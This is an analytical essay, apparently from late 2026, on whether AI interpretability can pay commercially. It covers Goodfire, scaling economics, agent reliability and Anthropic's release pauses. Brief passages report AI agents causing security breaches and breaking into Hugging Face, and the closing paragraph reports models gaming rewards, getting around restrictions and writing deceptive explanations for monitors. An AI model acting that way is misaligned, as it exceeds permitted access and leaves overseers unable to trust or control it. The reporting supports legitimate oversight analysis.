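Goodfire first planned to sell direct control over models. Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* described a product for editing a model's behaviour from the inside, with less need for expensive retraining or trial-and-error prompting. In December 2024 the company launched Ember, a hosted service based on sparse autoencoders. According to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, Ember let researchers adjust features from Llama 3.3 70B.

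In an example from Ember's launch announcement, Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three features, for partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion. A customer could see exactly what such a classifier relied on, but early tests only suggested that it might be cheaper or faster than prompting and fine-tuning.

Goodfire had retired its autoencoder demo and API by February 2026, about fourteen months after Ember's launch, according to an update to the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. One likely reason is that customers could steer models better by prompting, as AxBench had found.

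Goodfire's current product, Silico, is a tool for companies that build or adapt their own models. It has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses, designing models and extracting scientific knowledge from them, and includes monitoring under the first. A developer might use such a tool to find out why a model fails and then change its training. Prompting the model differently can't always achieve the same result.

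Part of what Goodfire can sell is engineering that customers would find tedious to do themselves. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* discusses collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights. Gathering them for 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, but about 28 hours at 30,000 tokens per second. Reaching such speeds required modifying the software that runs large models, because it takes shortcuts that make activations difficult to record. This service becomes more useful as models grow, though open-source developers could eventually provide it free.

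Silico also competes with tools that don't analyse a model's internals. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents, and that Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models, launched Watcher in February 2026. Watcher checks a coding agent's next action for risks such as leaking data or deleting files, and can block the action or ask a person to approve it.

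Goodfire's selling point is that activations are harder to fake than outward behaviour. Others in the same report prefer simpler evidence. Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company called Embroidery, considers a model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, and the software writer Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of network activity. Customers clearly want to monitor agents, but that doesn't show they will pay extra to monitor activations.

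### Selling scientific findings

The bitter lesson matters least in scientific discovery, where the customer buys the explanation itself. If larger biological models learn more that biologists don't know, interpretability researchers will have more to extract from them.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation that built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was one of Goodfire's earliest partners. In Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts and speeding up the institute's research. The announcement was meant to promote Goodfire, and Hsu did not name any resulting product.

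Goodfire found from Prima Mente's model that the length of DNA fragments in the blood helps to detect Alzheimer's. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes this as the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). The article also names the Mayo Clinic as a partner. Its headline understates the amount Goodfire raised, which was $150 million.

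To turn a finding like this into a product, someone must still confirm it in many more patients, develop a test and persuade doctors to use it. Suppose this costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of producing a test that earns $400 million. The finding is then worth 0.05 × $400 million − $10 million = $10 million on average, to be divided between the companies involved. If the chance of success is only 2%, the average result is a loss of $2 million.

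The finding is also easier to copy because it is simple. A rival who reads that fragment length matters can measure it without Prima Mente's model or Goodfire's tools. Selling analysis to many laboratories may therefore be a safer business than owning the discoveries, although partnerships don't always involve a fee.

### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first, for $7 million, in August 2024. Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others invested $50 million in April 2025. B Capital led the third round, which was announced in February 2026 in PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*.

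The announcements of Goodfire's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds describe its technology and plans but don't give its revenue or number of paying customers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its value comes from present customers and how much from hope of future sales. By comparison, when Baseten raised $1.5 billion in 2026, it reported that its revenue had grown about twentyfold in a year.

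Baseten raised ten times as much as Goodfire did that year, at valuations of $11 billion and $13 billion. This is weak evidence that investors prefer computation to understanding, because Baseten was founded five years before Goodfire and already had a large business. Investors can also reasonably back both companies, since customers that run more models have more models to monitor.

Anthropic's investment attracted attention because Anthropic has its own interpretability researchers. Amodei said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. But Anthropic put in only $1 million, or 2% of the round, so it may have invested to support a field it cares about without expecting a large profit.

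### OpenAI's offer and the November agreement

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand security breaches that its AI agents had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of that reporting, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or working with it in some other way.

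The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI under an assessment agreement that OpenAI announced on 17 November 2026. They will have access to internal models and to signals from training runs. Their main job is what Goodfire calls model forensics, examining a model's internal computation to find known risks and unexpected behaviour. According to IT之家, the results will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire plans to publish some of them over time.

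The agreement is in some ways more informative than the offer. OpenAI has its own interpretability researchers who could have done the work, so it presumably expects Goodfire's people or tools to add something. Any payment would be a better guide to their value than the $5 billion, which nobody paid. Independent safety assessment also serves purposes other than profit, such as reassuring governments and the public.

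The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on neurons. Several OpenAI employees praised that work extravagantly when Cammarata published it. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that the greatest enthusiasm came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists, including Leo Gao, thought the work was fine. If the people making an offer are more impressed than the specialists are, a high offer may partly reflect their excitement.

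### What a valuation proves

A valuation is the share price in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares. If Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation includes the new money, investors in that round paid $150 million for 12% of the company. Some well-informed people were willing to risk that sum, which is evidence against the claim that interpretability obviously has no commercial future.

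Investors could value Goodfire at $1.25 billion without expecting it to succeed. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a 5% chance of being worth $30 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is then $1.5 billion, so the shares look attractive at a $1.25 billion valuation. Someone who believes the numbered argument is probably right could therefore still buy them.

An acquisition price is a different kind of evidence, because the buyer can use the technology itself. To earn a 10% annual return on $5 billion, OpenAI would need Goodfire to bring in or save about $500 million a year. That is possible for a company with very large training runs. But OpenAI might also have paid to hire scarce researchers quickly or to keep them from working for rivals, and neither motive requires interpretability to be profitable in general.

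Goodfire's refusal is evidence of what its managers believe, since they know its customers and turned down a large gain. But founders are often optimistic, and money may not have been their only concern. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

Google and Rakuten deployed probes even though they had cheaper or simpler alternatives, which is evidence that probes are worth using now. Goodfire's valuation is mainly evidence that investors think more ambitious methods might become valuable later.

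### Whether a shared supplier can give one company an edge

Goodfire's plan to sell to several AI developers could make it rich without giving any of them an advantage. Suppose two laboratories compete for the same customers, and a monitoring tool costs $30 million a year. A laboratory that has the tool when its rival doesn't takes $100 million of profit from the rival. If both have it, neither gains customers. The annual result for one laboratory is then:

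| | Rival does not buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory buys | +$70 million | −$30 million |
| Laboratory does not buy | 0 | −$100 million |

Each laboratory does better by buying, whatever the other does, so both buy. Each ends up $30 million worse off than if neither had bought, and the supplier collects $60 million. In that case, good sales at Goodfire would be poor evidence that interpretability had paid off for its customers as a group.

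The result changes if the tool also leads people to use AI for work they would not otherwise have given it. If each laboratory earns another $50 million of profit as a result, it gains $20 million after paying for the tool. The tool then pays off commercially for both laboratories, although neither still has an advantage over the other.

Buying Goodfire could have given OpenAI an edge by keeping the tools from others, which may be why OpenAI would consider paying far more than financial investors had. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can still keep many findings about its own models private, and rivals could not apply most of them directly anyway. But Goodfire's researchers will learn general lessons about what to look for and can use at least some of that experience in work for others.

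Large laboratories can also develop probes without a supplier, as Google and Anthropic did. Google published the designs that worked best, so a competitor can reproduce the window probe from the formula. The training data is harder to copy, because a competitor has to collect its own examples. Google's cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled examples of attacks and of harmless questions that resemble them, and the company added samples of real traffic from its own products.

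## Whether returns to scale are diminishing, and what follows if they are

Google and Rakuten found uses for probes when scale was still improving models quickly. Advocates of more ambitious interpretability often predict that as each improvement takes more computation than the one before, companies will have to look for gains elsewhere, and understanding how models work will become worth paying for. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, writes that language models have proved the bitter lesson truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, but he asks what researchers should do when current methods run into diminishing returns.

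The prediction will come true only if scale becomes a worse investment than it is now and interpretability is a better investment than anything else the company could buy.

### The scaling law

Researchers summarise the effect of computation on a language model with a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*α*)

*L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts text, and *C* is the computation used in training. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody could predict every word perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant *A* sets its size, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it shrinks as *C* grows. *Scaling Laws*, by danielxmed, explains that loss plotted against computation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. A laboratory can therefore train a series of small models, extend the line, and commit a year of computing time based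 on the result.

If *α* = 0.05, for example, increasing computation tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by another 11% but requires ten times as much additional computation.

| Computation | Reducible loss left | Fall per extra unit of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 | 89.1% | 1.2 points |
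| 100 | 79.4% | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 0.0096 points |

Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times.

Measured by loss, returns have been diminishing for as long as people have trained language models. Companies scaled up anyway, so diminishing returns of this kind can't be enough to make them look for something else. The prediction holds only if the commercial value of an extra dollar of computation falls.

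### Commercial value per dollar

The return on an extra dollar is the product of three quantities:

value per dollar = (value per unit of loss removed) × (loss removed per unit of computation) × (computation per dollar)

Under the scaling law, each additional unit of compute adds less capability, while cheaper chips increase the compute a dollar buys. The value of added capability is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes Sam Altman's view that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, while the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If ten times the spending buys one step, the average return on spending doesn't fall as long as each step multiplies value by at least ten.

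Suppose a $1 billion model earns $3 billion. If a $10 billion model earns $20 billion, the extra $9 billion brings in $17 billion, or $1.89 per dollar, down from $3. If the larger model earns $40 billion instead, each extra dollar brings in $4.11. Even $1.89 is a good return, and the company should move money to interpretability only if it would earn more there.

The essay that quotes Altman objects that no one has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. It adds that economic value depends on what people want, which can change while the model stays the same.

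Returns also differ from task to task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, found that the best performance reliably achievable with a given amount of computation follows an S-shaped curve. On any one task, extra computation improves performance slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Scale can therefore be a poor investment for a company whose customers' tasks are near the top of the curve, but an excellent one if the customers need something models have only begun to do.

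### A plateau in pretraining

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most closely associated with scaling, told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling was ending. He dated it from 2020 to 2025 and called 2012 to 2020 an age of research. He said that training data was finite and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a return to research, this time with very large computers. This view also suits his current company, Safe Superintelligence, which has much less computing power than the biggest laboratories.

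Figures published a year later support his account of the preceding years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss *L*, and OpenAI measured it on internal code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8.

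The models still became much more capable during the plateau. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. To show how much this matters, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

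| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was larger and had the lowest loss, but both reasoning models scored higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. Kaplan also warns against comparing the heights of the two companies' curves, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

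The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the plateau may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden a real improvement.

The size of the later recovery is just as uncertain, because nobody knows the loss floor, *E*. Suppose *α* is 0.05 and the loss falls from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The required increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, depends heavily on *E*.

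| Assumed floor *E* | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 37 times |
| 0.3 | about 280 times |
| 0.5 | about 9,000 times |

Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly as models approach its lowest possible value, but he expects each small gain near that point to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve would be a bad guide to when scaling stops being worthwhile.

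### Progress in 2026

The evaluator METR measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the length of the largely software tasks models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

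A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, had found the same rate and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. The reasoning is sound, because a small budget item can grow tenfold in a year, but one that already takes up half the budget can't unless the whole budget grows too. By November the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures.

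Pretraining improved as well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. He doesn't say how much came from research rather than computation.

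Anthropic's disclosures suggest that better methods mattered a great deal. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Faisal concludes that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth of computation. But the figure covers single training runs, not the experiments Anthropic ran to find those better methods, which may also have used a lot of computation.

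There is less evidence of rapid progress on tasks that are hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautions that the acceleration may not extend beyond areas such as programming and mathematics.

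Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, whereas extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths more than 30 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more encouraging, estimating that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46% in October. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can improve a lot on long tasks and still fail too often to meet an 80% standard.

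### Progress and spending

Fast progress doesn't rule out falling returns, because spending has grown fast too. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. If all this money went into training at constant prices, the 1.8-fold increase in computation would cut the reducible loss by only about 3% with *α* at 0.05. Much of the money will go to serving customers instead, so the plans also depend partly on expected demand. A company may also keep spending at a poor return because it fears falling behind.

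The same problem affects the strongest evidence of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

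Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If a company makes progress twice as fast by spending three times as much, its progress per dollar has fallen by a third. METR's findings are strong evidence that progress isn't slowing, but they don't establish that the return on each dollar isn't falling. Outsiders would need to know how much revenue each generation of models earned and what it cost, including failed experiments, to settle that.

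Physical limits could make scale a worse investment even if demand stays strong. Casado, an investor enthusiastic about turning capital into AI capability, thinks the main constraint is now electrical power. When a company can't get more power at any reasonable price, an efficiency gain is worth more than the money it saves, because it provides effective compute the company couldn't have bought.

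China's laboratories already face a limit of this kind because they are short of chips, so they offer a rough but useful test of whether scarcity creates demand for understanding how models work. Alibaba's Qwen team did produce the clearest case of an explanation of a language model's internals leading to a better design, the gate that replaced outliers. But Chinese laboratories have also saved computation by following American ones closely, reusing proven efficiency gains and training on the outputs of stronger models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without doing this. Scarcity seems to have encouraged every way of saving computation, and copying may have been worth more than any original insight.

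### What companies buy when scaling slows

An efficiency multiplier *m* enters the scaling law alongside computation:

*L* = *E* + *A*·(*mC*)^(−*α*)

Under the law, such ideas therefore have the same diminishing returns as chips, because a second doubling of efficiency reduces loss by less than the first. When computation becomes more expensive, companies should be willing to pay more for any idea that saves it, whether the idea came from interpretability, a lucky guess or an automated search.

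Under the scaling law with *α* at 0.05, a company that moved 5% of its training computation to interpretability would increase its reducible loss by only about 0.26%. Interpretability would make up for this if it made the remaining computation 1.053 times as efficient. But taking the 5% from training for any other purpose would have the same small effect on loss, so the company should still choose the use with the highest return.

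The plateau of 2023 to 2025 was a rough test of the prediction. Pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years, and OpenAI found its gains in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the capability index doubles the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to a 21-fold increase in task length. Interpretability had no comparable success, and Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders less priority during the same period.

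Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, one of Sutton's two general methods, and it uses a great deal of computation. When scaling pretraining stopped delivering, companies scaled reinforcement learning instead. This was not an entirely fair test of interpretability, whose tools were cruder then than they are now. Companies may also have partly caused the plateau by neglecting pretraining because reinforcement learning offered more for the money.

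Pachocki notes that longer reasoning greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. It is also commercially attractive because a company pays for it one answer at a time and can charge customers for the difficult answers. A company must fund a research programme before anyone knows whether it will produce any findings.

Companies can also improve their training text or give their researchers more AI agents. Patel and Han found that better training text had contributed more than new model recipes. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computation to keep their coding agents for three months. If they are right about the value of agents, agents are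 a strong alternative to interpretability for a company's next dollar. Jaffe and Sherburn's results on how efficiently AI chooses experiments support the same conclusion.

Agents also make interpretability cheaper, but it would still have to be a better use of their time than simply proposing and testing changes.

### When mechanistic insight would be the better purchase

Interpretability may have its best opportunity if AI makes research labour plentiful while large experiments remain scarce. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computation preventing it. He thinks this refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that computation could still become a bottleneck later. He also considers it possible that much algorithmic progress depends on ideas that work only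 at large scale. If so, a company could have thousands of agents proposing changes but only enough chips to test a few of those changes properly.

Suppose the company can afford five large tests a year, 20% of tests succeed, and each success is worth $150 million. An interpretability programme that costs $50 million and raises the success rate to 30% adds half a success a year, worth $75 million, for a net gain of $25 million. The company could instead spend the $50 million on agents that run more small experiments before each large test.

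| Use of the $50 million | Success rate | Annual gain after cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 30% | $25 million |
| Agents, if small experiments predict poorly | 28% | $10 million |
| Agents, if small experiments predict well | 32% | $40 million |

Interpretability has the advantage here only if understanding a model's internals helps researchers predict what will work at scale better than running more small experiments would. It might sometimes do so. For example, small experiments alone could have missed gated attention, but an engineer who understood why large models develop attention sinks would have had a reason to test it at a larger size anyway. But this is only a plausible story about one design. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to predict, from the internals of small models, which of many changes will still help in large ones, and compare their predictions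 with an ordinary extrapolation of the scaling curves.

The insight must also outlast the model it came from, and it earns more if rivals can't quickly copy it.

There was demand for interpretability in 2026 even though scaling had not slowed down. OpenAI approached Goodfire during a year of very fast progress, after its own agents had caused security breaches. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI sought help because its models had become capable enough to cause expensive failures, which further scaling could make worse.

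## Whether reliability limits sales, and whether interpretability relieves the limit

OpenAI's approach to Goodfire suggests a reply to the numbered argument, and the reply doesn't depend on scaling slowing down. Businesses may already have models capable enough for much of their work, but hold back from using them because they fail unpredictably. If so, reliability limits sales more than capability does, and an AI developer would gain more by reducing the failures, or setting firm limits on them, than by making its next model more capable. Interpretability would pay off if it could reduce or limit the failures in this way.

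This reply claims that unreliability limits sales and that interpretability can relieve that limit. Each claim needs its own evidence, because unreliability could be costing AI companies a lot of money while interpretability does little to help because a cheaper method works better.

### How small error rates add up

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*ⁿ.

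| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will usually succeed. This difference looks trivial on a test of single steps.

The formula understates the reliability of agents that correct their own mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, errors remain on only 0.1% of steps. A good error detector can therefore improve reliability as much as a tenfold reduction in the model's error rate. The detector could be a probe, but it could also be a second model or an ordinary software test.

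Better models also make fewer errors in the first place. If failures arrive at a steady rate, METR's figure of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate implies that the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/27), so public models would reach 99% only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Businesses could then rely on models only for tasks much shorter than those the models can sometimes complete. But METR's figure has been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate the 23 minutes would become about four hours in a year. A sceptic can therefore argue that a company with unreliable agents should wait for the next model.

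### How reliable current agents are

The sceptic's advice assumes that reliability improves with capability. A Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this assumption in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers repeated each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

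Their measure of consistency is

consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is now the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the user at least knows what to expect. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency with two other scores, one for robustness to the changes they made and one for predictability, which depends on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately, since an average could hide a rare disaster.

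Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores behind the conclusion that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Telling its own successes from its failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |
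| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Whether the improvement is "small" depends partly on how it is measured. The shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, which might matter a great deal to a customer. The separate measures are more informative than the total. Agents became much better at following rules, such as checking a caller's identity before changing a booking, but their confidence hardly improved as an indicator of whether a run had succeeded. The fourth row of the table gives the probability that an agent was more confident after a successful run than after a failed one. It was 0.54 for the most accurate agent, and chance would give 0.5.

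Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results don't show how reliable current agents are. But an agent that succeeded 99% of the time on every task would necessarily score 0.96 for consistency, so enough capability would eventually make agents reliable too.

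Some of the measured unreliability has little to do with what models have learned. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, and results still varied from run to run. They attributed the remaining variation to computational details such as rounding errors and how many other requests a server is handling. Better serving software could reduce it without any interpretability research. Faulty tests also contributed to the measured unreliability. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and agents looked more accurate and better calibrated once the Princeton group removed those tasks.

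### Whether buyers hold back

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. They meant invented facts, inaccuracies and the work of checking for both. The result shows that the problem is widespread, but not that it reduces sales, since people can complain about a product and still buy it, as they do with unreliable trains. A survey of firms that had cancelled or limited an AI project, with their reasons and the sums involved, would be much better evidence.

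How much unreliability reduces sales depends on how customers use the model. Programmers read a coding assistant's suggestions before accepting them, and Rabanser and colleagues note that such assistants became popular despite their mistakes. When a customer-service agent issues refunds by itself, nobody checks them first. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement for an employee. Unreliability should therefore limit sales most in unsupervised work, where AI companies could charge the most because the customer saves a whole wage.

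*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens in software development when AI speeds up one part of the job. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

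Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. The fairer comparison leaves those agents out, but the gap is still very wide, with commits up 140% and releases up 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain it by human work that AI did not speed up, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how strong this effect is:

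output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code, review and output all start at 1. Raising code to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. With code at 2.8, making each hour of review twice as productive would raise output to 2.27. Under these assumptions, a tool that let reviewers trust AI's code sooner would be worth far more than a tool that wrote more of it.

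This is good evidence that the ability to write code no longer limits how much software people release, but weaker evidence that reliability does. Besides having code reviewed for mistakes, developers have to decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and find users. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, total use of new apps did not rise, even though developers launched more of them. Even perfectly reliable code would not make people want an app they have no use for. The study also followed developers who had already adopted the tools, so it measures how much value customers got from AI, not how many refused to buy it.

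### Releases that companies held back

Late in 2026, AI companies began to limit their own sales. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

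Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, a measure that affects revenue more directly. The pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly" and adds that Anthropic had still released updates to its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

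If a company has finished a model but won't sell it, something other than capability is clearly limiting sales. Suppose the model would earn $300 million of profit a month. Filters good enough to let the company release it two months earlier would be worth about $600 million, several times the $91 million saved by making a $1 billion training run 1.1 times as efficient. Anthropic and Google already use probes in such filters, so part of that value could fairly be credited to interpretability. But that part includes only what probes add to the separate classifiers, account checks and other defences that the company would use anyway.

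The pause concerns people who might misuse the model. It does not show that customers with honest purposes find Claude too unreliable, and better misuse filters would not stop a bank's agent from sending the wrong payment.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the company's long-term earnings. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which could have led some investors to buy shares.

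Some employees doubt that better filters will be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously. Daily Sabah's fuller account, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, gives two reasons for the fear. Reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get around restrictions, and the most advanced internal models reportedly write deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

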